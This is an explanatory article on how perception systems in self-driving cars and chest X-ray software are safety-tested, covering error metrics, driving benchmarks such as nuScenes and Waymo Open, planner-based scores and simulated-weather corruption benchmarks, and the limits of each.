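# Safety testing of perception systems in autonomous driving and medical imaging: the benchmarks and their limits

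## What must a safety test of a perception system show?

A perception system is the part of a machine that turns sensor data into statements about the world, which later decisions rely on. In an automated car, the statement might be "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead"; in a hospital, it might be "this X-ray shows a collapsed lung". Most current systems are neural networks trained on labelled examples, and some of their output will always be wrong. A safety test should show how often a system makes the errors that could injure someone, under the conditions in which people will use it. Many published results instead report average accuracy on a fixed collection of images, which is easier to measure.

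### A pedestrian at night

A car is on a city street after dark when a person steps off the kerb. GHSA's *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (2026), an analysis for the US state highway safety offices, projects from preliminary data that drivers killed 6,732 pedestrians in the United States in 2025. More than three-quarters of pedestrian deaths happen at night.

Cameras record colour and shape, which software needs to tell a cyclist from a post or read a traffic light. Lidar measures distance by timing how long laser light takes to return, and radar does the same with radio waves. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one test vehicle that carried eleven cameras, eight radars and a roof-mounted lidar with a range of over 100 metres. *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection* (2025) reports that darkness reduces contrast and adds noise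 in camera images but affects lidar less.

Software then processes these readings. Object detection puts a box around each object and names its class. Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel or lidar point, and tracking links detections from one moment to the next. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (Sathyam and Li, 2025) treats all three as essential to safe navigation. The planner, the software that then chooses path and speed, can only steer around or brake for what appears in the perception system's output.

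Lateness can do as much harm as a miss. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, compute the braking that an error calls for. For a pedestrian who is not moving along the road, their equations reduce to

a = v² / (2(R − v·t))

where v is the car's speed, R the distance to the pedestrian at detection and t the delay before the brakes act. Take a car at 40 km/h and a delay of 0.3 seconds. Detection at 20 metres requires a deceleration of 3.7 m/s², which is firm braking. Detection at 10 metres, 0.9 seconds later, requires 9.3 m/s², close to the 10 m/s² that Kaul and colleagues take as the limit of emergency braking.

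### A collapsed lung on an X-ray

The medical example is a pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. It can be life-threatening, and a chest X-ray is the usual first test, as *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* explains. Software for this task performs image classification, which means it assigns a whole image to a diagnostic category, such as "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax". Many products also colour the suspicious region. A doctor looks at the image and the software's output, then decides whether to order a CT scan or insert a tube to drain the air. If the doctor and the software both miss the air, treatment is delayed, which is especially dangerous for a patient on a ventilator.

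Driving and medical imaging differ in how much time is available and whether a person reviews the output. A car receives a continuous stream of readings and must often act within a fraction of a second, with no one to check each detection. If the software misses an object in one frame, it may detect it in the next, but errors can also persist. In one recording that Kaul and colleagues analysed, a detector missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. A medical classifier usually judges a single study and gets no second frame, but a clinician may have minutes to review the same image and can overrule the result.

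### Counting errors

Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, tested Fujifilm's commercial software CXR-AID on emergency and intensive-care patients at one Tokyo hospital. The patients lay on their backs for the X-ray, which makes a pneumothorax hard to see. The reference standard, the answer a test treats as true, was a CT scan taken within six hours of the X-ray. Each side of the chest counted as one case.

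| | CT shows a pneumothorax | CT shows none |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags one | 76 hits | 19 false alarms |
| Software flags none | 38 misses | 321 correct rejections |
| Total | 114 | 340 |

Three ratios follow from the table:

- Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of real positives that the system finds: 76/114, or 67%.
- Specificity is the share of real negatives that it correctly passes: 321/340, or 94%.
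- Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 76/95, or 80%.

Some patients contributed several cases. After correcting for this, Nakamura and colleagues estimated sensitivity at 61.0% and specificity at 94.3%. Skin folds caused ten of the 19 false alarms.

A safety test must report more than one ratio. *Evaluating AI Models for Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* describes a model with a sensitivity of 88% and a precision of 55% on 2,000 images, half of them positive. At those rates, the model correctly flagged 880 images and raised about 720 false alarms on the 1,000 images without pneumothorax, so its specificity was only about 28%. Precision also falls when the condition is rarer among the patients, even if the model stays the same.

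The ratios also depend on the operating point, which is the score above which a classifier reports a finding. In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, the developer's threshold of 0.208 gave a sensitivity of 76% for pneumothorax in hospital inpatients. A threshold of 0.079 raised sensitivity to 96% but lowered specificity to 71.4%. The loss of specificity was clear, but the sample contained too few positive cases to establish the gain in sensitivity statistically (p = 0.103). Researchers often summarise performance over all thresholds, although a deployed system uses only one at a time. The usual summaries are AUROC (the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one) and, for detectors, average precision (precision summarised over all levels of recall).

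Object detectors also need a rule for what counts as a hit. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) describes a common one, which divides the area shared by the predicted and true boxes by the total area they cover, and accepts the detection if the ratio reaches a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.7. Correct rejections have no natural count, because a street scene contains countless places where no pedestrian stands. Driving tests therefore usually report precision and recall but not specificity.

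### Conditions of use and kinds of test

An operational design domain is the set of conditions, namely the roads, area, speeds and weather, in which a developer intends an automated driving system to work. The test vehicle that NTSB describes could drive itself only on routes mapped in advance, at up to 45 mph, and outside heavy rain and snow. Its developer, Uber's automated driving unit, set no limit on lighting, so testing only in daylight would have left part of the domain untested. The nearest medical equivalent is the intended use, which states what findings a product should detect, on which images and in which patients. CXR-AID's developer built it to find nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and pneumothorax on chest X-rays. A good result for pneumothorax therefore doesn't show how well it finds nodules or consolidation.

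Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. A new scanner, city or season can cause it. Researchers imitate some shifts with corruptions, which are controlled degradations such as added blur or fog. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, tested a network that classified 90.68% of clean images of bowel tissue correctly. When they added random motion blur, it was right only about 40% of the time. Some systems include out-of-distribution detection, which detects inputs unlike the training data so that the system can abstain or warn.

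A corner case is a rare or unfamiliar object, scene or sensor condition that a system is likely to handle badly. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in a dataset without being evidence of the thing labelled. Chest tubes are a plausible shortcut for detecting pneumothorax, since doctors insert them to treat it. Nakamura and colleagues found tubes in 45% of the cases that CXR-AID detected and 42% of those it missed, which gives no sign that the software relied on them.

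Benchmarks and testing frameworks both produce evidence about safety. A benchmark is a fixed dataset with reference answers and a scoring rule, which developers use to compare systems. It is cheap to run and repeatable, and the system's output does not affect the next image. A testing framework is a procedure for producing safety evidence, such as a track protocol, a standard or a clinical study design, and it may include benchmarks.

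In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three production SUVs on a test track at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk at night, varying its clothing and the street lighting. The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 trials, ranging from 2% for the Subaru to 88% for the Mazda. Such results go out of date quickly. In track tests by AAA, the US motoring association, the share of night-time impacts that cars avoided rose from 0% in 2019 to 60% in 2025 (Carrier Management, 2025).

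### Four questions for any test

A test result is stronger evidence of safety when the test data match the conditions of use and include rare failures, when the score weights errors by how dangerous they are, and when the component's result carries over to the whole system.

A test can differ from the conditions of use in details that no one thought important. In Kidd and Spivey's trials, the Honda and the Mazda did not slow for a mannequin in black clothing with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, although such strips make people easier for human drivers to recognise. Road workers wear clothing with similar features. Testing organisations worldwide use mannequins that meet fixed specifications, and Kidd and Spivey suspect that this encourages manufacturers to design for the mannequin. If so, a car that does well in the standard test could still perform badly around road workers.

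The rate of a rare failure is hard to estimate from a small number of cases. In the Tokyo study, CXR-AID missed only one large pneumothorax, the kind most likely to need a drainage tube. Its sensitivity for these cases was 97.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 83.6% to 99.6%. The data are therefore compatible with a miss rate anywhere from about one in six to one in 250, a difference that would matter greatly to a hospital. A larger dataset would narrow the interval, but it would give no information about presentations of the disease that it does not include.

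Standard detection scores weight all errors equally. As Kaul and colleagues point out, missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a vehicle 10 metres ahead on a collision course. They rated the errors of several systems on two public driving datasets by the braking or steering each would demand, and 65% to 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. They chose those thresholds themselves, but with any similar thresholds the harmless errors will dominate an average. False alarms need a separate scale, since a phantom obstacle causes needless braking. In one of their examples, a phantom obstacle persisted for 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by a total of about 26 km/h.

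Averages mislead here because the effect of a miss depends on how the planner responds. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analyses controllers that brake as hard as the most urgent object requires. With such a controller, the detector can miss every distant vehicle, or one of two objects that each justify hard braking, without changing how the car drives. If it misses the only urgent object, the car doesn't brake. Timing also matters, so *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) combines a detection's quality with its relevance and delay. In medical imaging, CXR-AID found 97.4% of large pneumothoraces but 44.9% of small ones, many of which doctors can safely leave alone. Its overall sensitivity of 61.0% therefore reflects the mix of cases as much as the danger of the misses.

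Evidence is mixed on whether a component's test result carries over to the whole system. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put 16 lidar detectors into the same simulated car and compared their benchmark scores with the number of collisions. The correlation was 0.903 for average precision and rose to 0.955 when nearby objects counted for more. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a weaker correlation in simulation, 0.699, for mean average precision, and 0.925 for their own score, which also penalises boxes placed too far away or too small to cover the object. Ordinary scores therefore seem a fair guide to which of several detectors is better, but a correlation does not show how many collisions the best one would cause. Schreier and colleagues also caution that they used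 a single planner and that another might depend on different cues.

A system can also fail after it detects an object. In a fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, the sensors of Uber's test vehicle detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

In the clinic, the rest of the system is the doctor who uses the software's output. Nakamura and colleagues had three residents and three specialists read X-rays first without CXR-AID's output and then with it. For large pneumothoraces, the residents' sensitivity rose from 71.4% to 88.9%. The software alone reached 97.4%, so the residents must have passed over some cases that it had correctly marked. The display may have contributed, because CXR-AID colours a suspicious region without indicating which of its three findings it has detected. The specialists' sensitivity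 did not rise significantly, but they raised fewer false alarms, and their specificity rose from 90.9% to 95.6%. Testing the software alone would not have predicted either result.

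## What do the standard driving datasets measure?

The public benchmarks for driving are collections of recordings made by cars with cameras, and usually a lidar, as they drive through a city. People draw boxes around the objects in the recordings, and researchers measure how closely a detector's boxes match the human ones. The scoring rules affect which errors developers work to remove.

### Five datasets

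KITTI (2012) became the model for later driving datasets. It contains lidar and forward-facing stereo camera recordings from drives around the German city of Karlsruhe, with labels only for objects that appear in the front view. Cityscapes (2016) tests segmentation and contains 25,000 labelled images from 50 cities, but no lidar. Neither dataset includes scenes at night or in rain.

Three larger datasets followed. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) recorded *nuScenes* by driving two small electric cars with all-round sensors through Boston and Singapore. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) presented the Waymo Open Dataset, which the robotaxi company Waymo recorded with its own fleet. Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) chose six US cities for *Argoverse 2* for their variety. Motorcycles and mopeds, for example, are 15 times as common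 in Miami as in Detroit. The driving time and frame count given below for Argoverse 2 are calculated from its 1,000 scenes of 15 seconds, with ten labelled frames per second.

| | KITTI | Cityscapes | nuScenes | Waymo Open | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | Karlsruhe | 50 cities | Boston, Singapore | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | Six US cities |
| Sensors | Stereo cameras, 1 lidar | Cameras | 6 cameras, 5 radars, 1 lidar | 5 cameras, 5 lidars | 9 cameras, 2 lidars |
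| Driving time | 1.5 hours | Separate images | 5.5 hours | 6.4 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Labelled frames | 15,000 | 25,000 | 40,000 | 230,000 | 150,000 |
| Classes | 8 (3 scored) | 30 | 23 (10 scored) | 4 | 30 (26 scored) |
| Night and weather | No night or rain | No night or rain | 12% night, 19% rain | About 10% night | Several seasons, some snow |

Researchers have since made corrupted copies of such datasets, with added fog or missing lidar beams, to cover conditions that the originals lack.

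None of the three newer datasets is a random sample of driving. Caesar and colleagues picked their 1,000 scenes by hand from 15 hours of recordings, favouring busy intersections, jaywalkers, construction sites and rare vehicles. Wilson and colleagues also selected crowded and unusual scenes, because "much of driving is boring". Selection makes each minute of the test more informative, but nobody can convert an error rate on these datasets into a rate per kilometre of ordinary driving, because the organisers chose the proportion of difficult scenes.

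All five benchmarks keep their test labels private. Entrants run their detector on the test recordings and upload its output to a server, which computes the score. This stops them from training on those labels, although a team that enters repeatedly can still tune its detector to the scores. Papers may instead report results on a validation set with public labels, as *OmniScene* (2025) does for nuScenes.

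The private portions of nuScenes and Waymo each contain 150 scenes of 20 seconds, or 50 minutes of driving, and Argoverse 2's contains about 38 minutes. A dangerous situation that arises once in a hundred hours would probably not appear in any of them unless the organisers looked for it.

The test scenes of nuScenes and Argoverse 2 also resemble the training scenes, since both come from the same cities in similar proportions. Sun and colleagues took their test scenes from areas that they had kept out of the training data. They also trained one pedestrian detector on Phoenix and Mountain View and another on San Francisco, then tested both in San Francisco. The first scored 29.7 and the second 47.6 on a version of average precision that also accounts for heading accuracy. The Phoenix and Mountain View data contained only about a tenth as many labelled pedestrians, which may explain much of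 the gap, but a good score on familiar streets is still weak evidence of how well a detector will work in a new city.

Rankings can also change with the amount of training data. When Caesar and colleagues trained on about as much data as KITTI contains, a lidar detector called PointPillars did no better than a simple camera detector. With all the nuScenes data, it was clearly stronger. Some developers now train on far more data; *STELLAR* (2026) used over 50 million driving examples. Wilson and colleagues deliberately kept Argoverse 2 no larger than its predecessors, because a bigger benchmark would exclude many university groups. As a result, the best design on public data may not be the best one at industrial scale.

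### From overlap to a score

KITTI and Waymo match predicted boxes with labelled ones using intersection over union (IoU), the overlap ratio introduced earlier. For 3D boxes, the ratio is of volumes instead of areas. Both benchmarks require an IoU of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians.

The same position error lowers IoU more for a small object. Sun and colleagues use typical lengths of 4.73 metres for a vehicle and 0.9 metres for a pedestrian. Suppose a detector places a box of the right size 0.3 metres too far along its length. For the vehicle, IoU is (4.73 − 0.3)/(4.73 + 0.3) = 0.88, which passes easily. For the pedestrian, it is (0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5, exactly at the limit. With a few more centimetres of error, the pedestrian detection would count as both a miss and a false alarm.

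nuScenes uses the distance between the centres of the two boxes on the ground instead. Caesar and colleagues made this choice because cameras judge distance poorly. Under IoU matching, the camera detectors they compared scored zero on pedestrians and bicycles, so the benchmark could not rank them. They average the results over thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. The widest is forgiving: it accepts a pedestrian whose predicted position is almost 4 metres off, which could put her in the next lane.

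Average precision then measures how many objects a detector finds before it starts to raise false alarms. The detector attaches a confidence to every box, and the benchmark goes through the boxes from the most to the least confident. Take four real pedestrians and five boxes, which in order of confidence are a hit, a hit, a false alarm, a hit and a false alarm. Precision is 1/1 at the first hit, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third, and the detector never finds the fourth pedestrian. Each pedestrian accounts for a quarter of recall, so average precision is

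0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) = 0.69

Mean average precision, or mAP, is average precision averaged over classes and, in nuScenes, over the four distance thresholds. All ten scored classes carry equal weight, so traffic cones count as much as pedestrians. Caesar and colleagues report almost the same mAP for PointPillars and the camera detector MonoDIS, 30.5% and 30.4%. But PointPillars scored 59.7% on pedestrians and MonoDIS only 37.0%. MonoDIS made up the difference mainly on bicycles, barriers and cones.

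The main nuScenes score adds a measure of how accurate the matched boxes are. It uses five average errors:

- position, in metres
- size, as 1 minus the IoU after aligning the boxes
- orientation, in radians
- velocity, in metres per second
- attributes, as the share of wrong labels such as "sitting" for a standing person

The nuScenes detection score, NDS, combines them with mAP:

NDS = (5 × mAP + the sum of the five terms 1 − min(1, error)) / 10

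For a detector with an mAP of 0.40 and errors of 0.6, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, this gives

(5 × 0.40 + 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 10 = (2.0 + 3.0) / 10 = 0.50

A detector can make up for missed objects by describing the others more accurately. If mAP in this example fell to 0.36 and the attribute error fell from 0.2 to zero, NDS would still be 0.50. The formula also caps each error at 1. MonoDIS misjudged velocity by 1.55 m/s on average, more than the 1.3 m/s at which a moving pedestrian in nuScenes typically walks. It scored zero for velocity, as it would have with an error of 10 m/s. PointPillars, with a velocity error of 0.32 m/s, reached an NDS of 45.3%, compared with 38.4% for MonoDIS.

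Scores on nuScenes rose quickly in its early years. The best entry in the 2019 challenge, from the company Megvii, had an mAP of 52.8% and an NDS of 63.3%. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) gives an mAP of 65% for another entry a year later.

### Errors that cost the same

Waymo's labels extend to 75 metres from the car. Missing a pedestrian 45 metres off the car's path lowers recall as much as missing one 8 metres ahead.

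Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, showed that NDS also barely depends on which vehicles a detector misses. They took the correct labels for nuScenes and deleted five vehicles from each scene. NDS was roughly the same whether the deleted vehicles were distant or nearby, and whether they were fast or slow. Similarly, a false detection directly in front of the car lowers mAP about as much as one 30 metres behind it.

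Reporting results by distance helps somewhat. Sun and colleagues tested a lidar detector whose average precision for vehicles was 63.3 overall, but 82.3 within 30 metres and 35.7 beyond 50 metres. Its average precision for pedestrians within 30 metres was 71.3. A breakdown by distance still doesn't separate people in the road from people on the pavement.

Detection scores also do not measure how long an error lasts. nuScenes has two labelled frames per second, so missing one pedestrian for three seconds counts as six missed boxes, the same as missing six different pedestrians for one frame each. Tracking software can often fill a one-frame gap, but a car at 40 km/h travels 33 metres in three seconds.

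For their separate tracking benchmark, Caesar and colleagues measured the time from an object's first appearance to its first detection, and the longest gap in its track. If the system never detects an object, the object's whole duration counts. The leading entry in their 2019 tracking challenge averaged 0.96 seconds to first detection and 1.38 seconds for the longest gap. A detector with a higher NDS can still leave longer gaps. Megvii's detector scored 25 points above MonoDIS on NDS, but with a simpler tracker its longest gap averaged 3.74 seconds, compared with 3.35 seconds for MonoDIS.

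### Weighting errors by danger

The simplest remedy is to weight each object. If one pedestrian is 8 metres away and another is 45 metres away, ordinary recall is 50% whichever one the detector misses. Weighting each pedestrian by the inverse of their distance gives weights of 1/8 and 1/45, so recall is 85% if the detector misses the far pedestrian and 15% if it misses the near one. Weighting false alarms in the same way gives a criticality-weighted precision, in which a phantom obstacle just ahead lowers the score more than one far away.

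Distance alone is a crude measure of danger because danger also depends on motion. Time to collision includes motion by dividing the distance to an object by the speed at which the gap is closing. At 40 km/h, a car will reach a pedestrian standing 20 metres ahead in 1.8 seconds, but it will never reach a van 20 metres ahead that is driving at the same speed. Kaul and colleagues use similar reasoning to compute braking effort. However, these weights require a prediction of how each object will move. A score based on constant motion would count missing a person walking along the kerb as harmless until she turned into the road.

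Planner-based scores feed the detections to planning software and measure how much the plan changes, which avoids hand-made weights. Philion and colleagues introduced the best-known example, PKL (planning KL-divergence). They trained a neural network on 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes to predict where a human driver would go. The network takes a map and the objects around the car over the previous two seconds, and outputs a probability for every 0.3-metre square around the car at each moment in the next few seconds.

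To score a detector, they run this planner once with the labelled objects and once with the detected ones. If p is the probability of a position in the first case and q in the second, the difference at one moment is

D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

summed over all positions. PKL adds up these differences over the moments ahead. It is zero if the plans are identical, and lower is better.

In a simplified case, the planner can only stop or drive on, and given the true objects, it assigns a probability of 90% to stopping and 10% to driving on. If the detector misses a pedestrian in the road and the probabilities swap, D is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If it misses a distant parked car and the probability of stopping falls only to 89%, D is about 0.0005.

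On real detections, Megvii's detector got its worst PKL score on the validation data when it falsely detected a vehicle, which made the truck ahead seem to be reversing. Its best score came while the car was waiting at a traffic light, where it falsely detected several pedestrians but this did not affect the decision to wait.

Philion and colleagues also asked online workers which of two sets of errors in the same scene was more dangerous, using 75 scenes on which PKL and NDS disagreed. The workers sided with PKL in 79% of 730 responses. This shows that PKL matches lay intuition better than NDS does, but it is weaker evidence about crashes, particularly as some workers' comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task.

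Guo and colleagues then scored every entry in the nuScenes challenge with PKL. The rank correlation between PKL and mAP was 0.93 across all entries but only 0.47 among those with an mAP above 0.45, so the choice of score matters most when a developer is comparing good detectors.

Their results also expose a weakness of PKL as a safety measure. At night, the mAP of one leading entry fell from 0.65 to 0.39, while its PKL improved from 0.65 to 0.25. Guo and colleagues suggest that emptier streets make planning easier. An average like this can look reassuring even if the detector misses a pedestrian who steps into the road. Guo and colleagues also used the median PKL over all frames to limit the influence of outliers. That is sensible for ranking detectors, but it also limits the influence of rare, dangerous misses.

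### Do the new scores predict driving better?

According to Schreier and colleagues, none of the earlier proposals came with quantitative evidence that its score tracked driving performance more closely than average precision did. They provided some evidence of this kind by testing 16 lidar detectors in a simulator. Besides counting collisions, they used 36 routes to give each detector a "driving score", which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. Their planner-based score was the average distance between the path planned from true objects and the path planned from detections.

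| Score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS (without the attribute term) | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Planner-based path difference | 0.784 | 0.770 |

The planner-based score was a worse predictor than plain average precision, clearly so for collisions. Weighting by inverse distance improved the prediction of collisions but worsened the prediction of the driving score, because it favoured detectors that made the car cautious and slow to finish its route. That may be an acceptable trade-off for a safety test.

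Small differences between these figures mean little, because with only 16 detectors, a 95% confidence interval around 0.903 runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.97. Even that interval assumes the detectors are independent, but they were eight designs at two stages of training. Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL or any score based on time to collision, so the case for both still rests on reasoning and, for PKL, on the survey of online workers.

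The main objection to planner-based scores is that they depend on the chosen planner. If people on the pavement don't affect a planner's output, a detector can miss all of them without penalty. A more cautious planner would slow down near them, so the same detector would score worse. PKL's planner is also imperfect. The position it rated most likely was on average 1.27 metres from where the car went. Guo and colleagues note that the planner isn't given the car's destination, so at an intersection it may be unable to determine whether to turn left or right.

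PKL also measures how much the plan changes, whether or not the change is dangerous. It rose to 199 when Guo and colleagues surrounded the car with five phantom vehicles at 3 metres, but averaged only about 55 when Philion and colleagues removed every detection. A car surrounded by phantoms would probably stop, while a car that detects nothing would drive into whatever was in its way.

This dependence on the planner is useful to a developer who knows which planner the car will use and can test the detector with it. It is a drawback for a public benchmark, because entrants use different planners and may change them with any software update. Ordinary average precision, with separate results for nearby objects in the car's path, would be less sophisticated but easier to compare.

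### Labels, rare classes and computing time

All of these scores assume that the labels are correct. Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, reviewed 78 traffic-scene datasets and found that inconsistent or insufficient labels were a recurring weakness. When a labeller overlooks a pedestrian, the benchmark records a false alarm if the detector finds that pedestrian and no error if the detector doesn't. People and detectors are likely to struggle with the same dark or half-hidden figures, so the measured miss rate will tend to be too low in the cases that matter most. A benchmark cannot establish a miss rate of one in 1,000 if its labellers overlook one pedestrian in 200.

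Labelling rules remove other hard cases. The Waymo Open Dataset (Sun et al.) excludes any object that no laser point has hit, and nuScenes (Caesar et al.) includes only objects with at least one lidar or radar reading. An object that these sensors fail to register therefore drops out of the test instead of counting as a miss. Argoverse 2 has labels only within five metres of the drivable area.

Conversely, a low score can reflect objects that hardly matter for driving. PointPillars had an average precision of about 1% for bicycles in nuScenes. When Caesar and colleagues counted only bicycles on roads and pavements, the average precision rose to 30%. They suggest the rest were mostly parked and partly hidden.

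Rare classes are often left out of the score. In nuScenes, the most common class has about 10,000 times as many labels as the rarest. Caesar and colleagues merged similar classes and dropped those with fewer than 10,000 labels, which left ten of the original 23. Wheelchairs, strollers, ambulances, animals and debris are labelled in the dataset but don't affect the score. Children are scored as part of a single pedestrian class, so a detector that often missed them could still score well. The Waymo dataset scores cyclists separately, but its 67,000 lidar labels for them come from only 620 tracks, compared with 23,000 tracks for pedestrians.

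Wilson and colleagues tried to fix this by making sure that each of their 26 scored classes has at least 6,000 boxes. That number overstates the variety, because one wheelchair that stays in view for a 15-second scene produces 150 boxes at ten labelled frames per second. The 6,000 boxes could therefore come from as few as 40 wheelchairs. A random 15% of the scenes, the share in the test set, would then contain about six. Researchers have built separate anomaly datasets for objects too rare or strange to have a class at all.

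The main scores also leave out computing time. The benchmark compares a detector's boxes with the labels for the moment the sensors took their readings, however long the computation took. On the road, the scene has changed by the time the boxes reach the planner. A moving car in nuScenes travels at 6.6 m/s on average, so after 0.3 seconds it is 2 metres from where the sensors recorded it. A box that matched the car's original position perfectly would then fail the 0.5-metre and 1-metre thresholds, unless the software had predicted the movement.

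Wilson and colleagues mention streaming perception, which evaluates both accuracy and delay, but neither mAP nor NDS includes it. This omission favours large, slow networks. Sathyam and Li list computing demands among the main obstacles to using such networks in cars, so the detector at the top of a leaderboard may run too slowly in a car.

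## Do driving benchmarks reproduce bad weather, darkness and failing sensors?

Standard driving datasets contain few of the conditions in which sensors work badly. *S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites US highway figures that link about 21% of crashes, and nearly 5,000 deaths a year, to weather or poor road conditions. Recording enough fog and snow to test a detector is slow and expensive, so most researchers digitally add them to recordings made in good weather. A few datasets contain real bad weather, which researchers can use to check how far to trust results from artificial weather.

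### Adding fog to a clear day

To make a corruption benchmark, researchers take labelled frames from the public part of a dataset such as KITTI or nuScenes. They simulate one fault, such as fog, in each frame at a fixed severity, and repeat this for every fault and severity. They then run existing detectors on the altered frames, usually without retraining, and score the output against the original labels.

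Corruption benchmarks add effects such as fog to clear frames and reuse the original labels. This removes one weakness of the standard datasets, which omit objects that the sensors failed to register. If the added fog hides a pedestrian who was labelled in the clear frame, failing to detect her still counts as a miss.

Some of the models rest on physics. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Robo3D*, calculate the strength of a lidar reflection in fog as

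i′ = i × e^(−2αr)

where i is the strength in clear air, r is the distance to the object and α describes how much light the fog removes per metre. The factor of 2 is there because the light travels out and back. The program also calculates the strongest reflection from the fog itself. If this exceeds the reflection from the object, a false point in mid-air replaces the real one.

*MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses three levels of fog, with visibilities of 300, 150 and 50 metres. A common conversion sets the attenuation coefficient α to about 3 divided by the visibility. The lidar reflection from an object 20 metres away then keeps 67% of its strength at the first level, 45% at the second and 9% at the third. The larger drop at the third level may explain why the detectors tested coped well with the first two levels and did much worse at the third.

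Other simulations are cruder. In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) imitate darkness with a single scale factor of 0.5, 0.4 or 0.3, which does not reproduce the headlights, lit signs and deep shadows of a real street at night. They imitate camera failure by deleting the images from two, four or five of the car's six cameras. Kong and colleagues imitate the weak reflections from dark paint by deleting a random share of the lidar points on vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles.

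*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) presents the broadest of these benchmarks, with 27 corruption types. *RCP-Bench* (Du, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to collaborative perception, in which several cars share sensor data. One of its three datasets also includes a roadside camera. Medical researchers have used the same method in MedMNIST-C.

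| | Original recordings | Corrupted sensors | Types | Severities | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo | Cameras and lidar | 27 (24 on KITTI) | 5 | 24 |
| Robo3D | KITTI, SemanticKITTI, nuScenes, Waymo | Lidar | 8 | 3 | 34 |
| RoboBEV (Xie and colleagues) | nuScenes | Mainly cameras | 8 | 3 | 33 |
| MSC-Bench | nuScenes | Cameras and lidar | 16 | 3 | 10 |
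| RCP-Bench | OPV2V, V2XSet, DAIR-V2X | Cameras | 14 | 5 | 10 |

Three of these groups each made a corrupted copy of nuScenes and called it nuScenes-C, and two each made a KITTI-C. The copies contain different faults, so a nuScenes-C score means little unless readers know which group's copy was used.

### How far the scores fall

Dong and colleagues tested ten detectors on their version of nuScenes. The table gives the mean average precision (mAP) of four of them, averaged over the five severity levels.

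| | CenterPoint (lidar) | BEVFormer (cameras) | TransFusion (both) | BEVFusion (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frames | 59.3 | 41.7 | 66.4 | 68.5 |
| Rain | 56.1 | 25.0 | 65.4 | 66.1 |
| Snow | 55.9 | 5.7 | 63.3 | 62.8 |
| Fog | 43.8 | 32.8 | 53.7 | 54.1 |
| Strong sunlight | 54.2 | 41.7 | 55.1 | 64.4 |
| Part of lidar view lost | 20.8 | – | 24.6 | 27.2 |
| Faulty motion compensation | 11.0 | – | 9.0 | 27.6 |

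Snow removed 86% of the mean average precision (mAP) of BEVFormer, a camera-based detector, but only 6% of that of CenterPoint, which uses lidar. For the detectors with lidar, the worst faults were unrelated to weather, so weather tests alone would not reveal them. A lidar records its points while the car is moving, so software must use the car's estimated motion to shift them into a common coordinate frame. When Dong and colleagues added small errors to this estimate, TransFusion also lost 86% of its mAP.

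The effect of a corruption also depends on the dataset. Simulated snow reduced the average precision of the lidar detector PointPillars for cars in KITTI from 78.4 to 36.5, but reduced its mAP in nuScenes only from 27.7 to 27.6. Dong and colleagues suggest that nuScenes detectors cope better because their training data include real rain. The sensor may also matter, since Kong and colleagues found that detectors trained on the 64-beam lidar data of KITTI and Waymo were more sensitive to snow than those trained on the sparser nuScenes data. They think detectors learn to tolerate local noise when trained on sparse data.

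An average over all corruptions can hide a serious weakness. On KITTI, PV-RCNN, which uses only lidar, averaged 72.6, and Focals Conv, which also uses a camera, averaged 71.9. In fog, PV-RCNN scored 79.5 and Focals Conv 44.6. The fog degraded both of Focals Conv's sensors, while many of the other tests corrupted only its lidar, which raised its average. The two averages also cover different tests, because PV-RCNN has no camera to corrupt.

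In the nuScenes results above, both detectors that combine camera and lidar did better in fog than CenterPoint, which uses lidar alone, so adding a camera doesn't always make detection worse. A developer therefore has to test the detector that the car will use, with the same sensors and training data.

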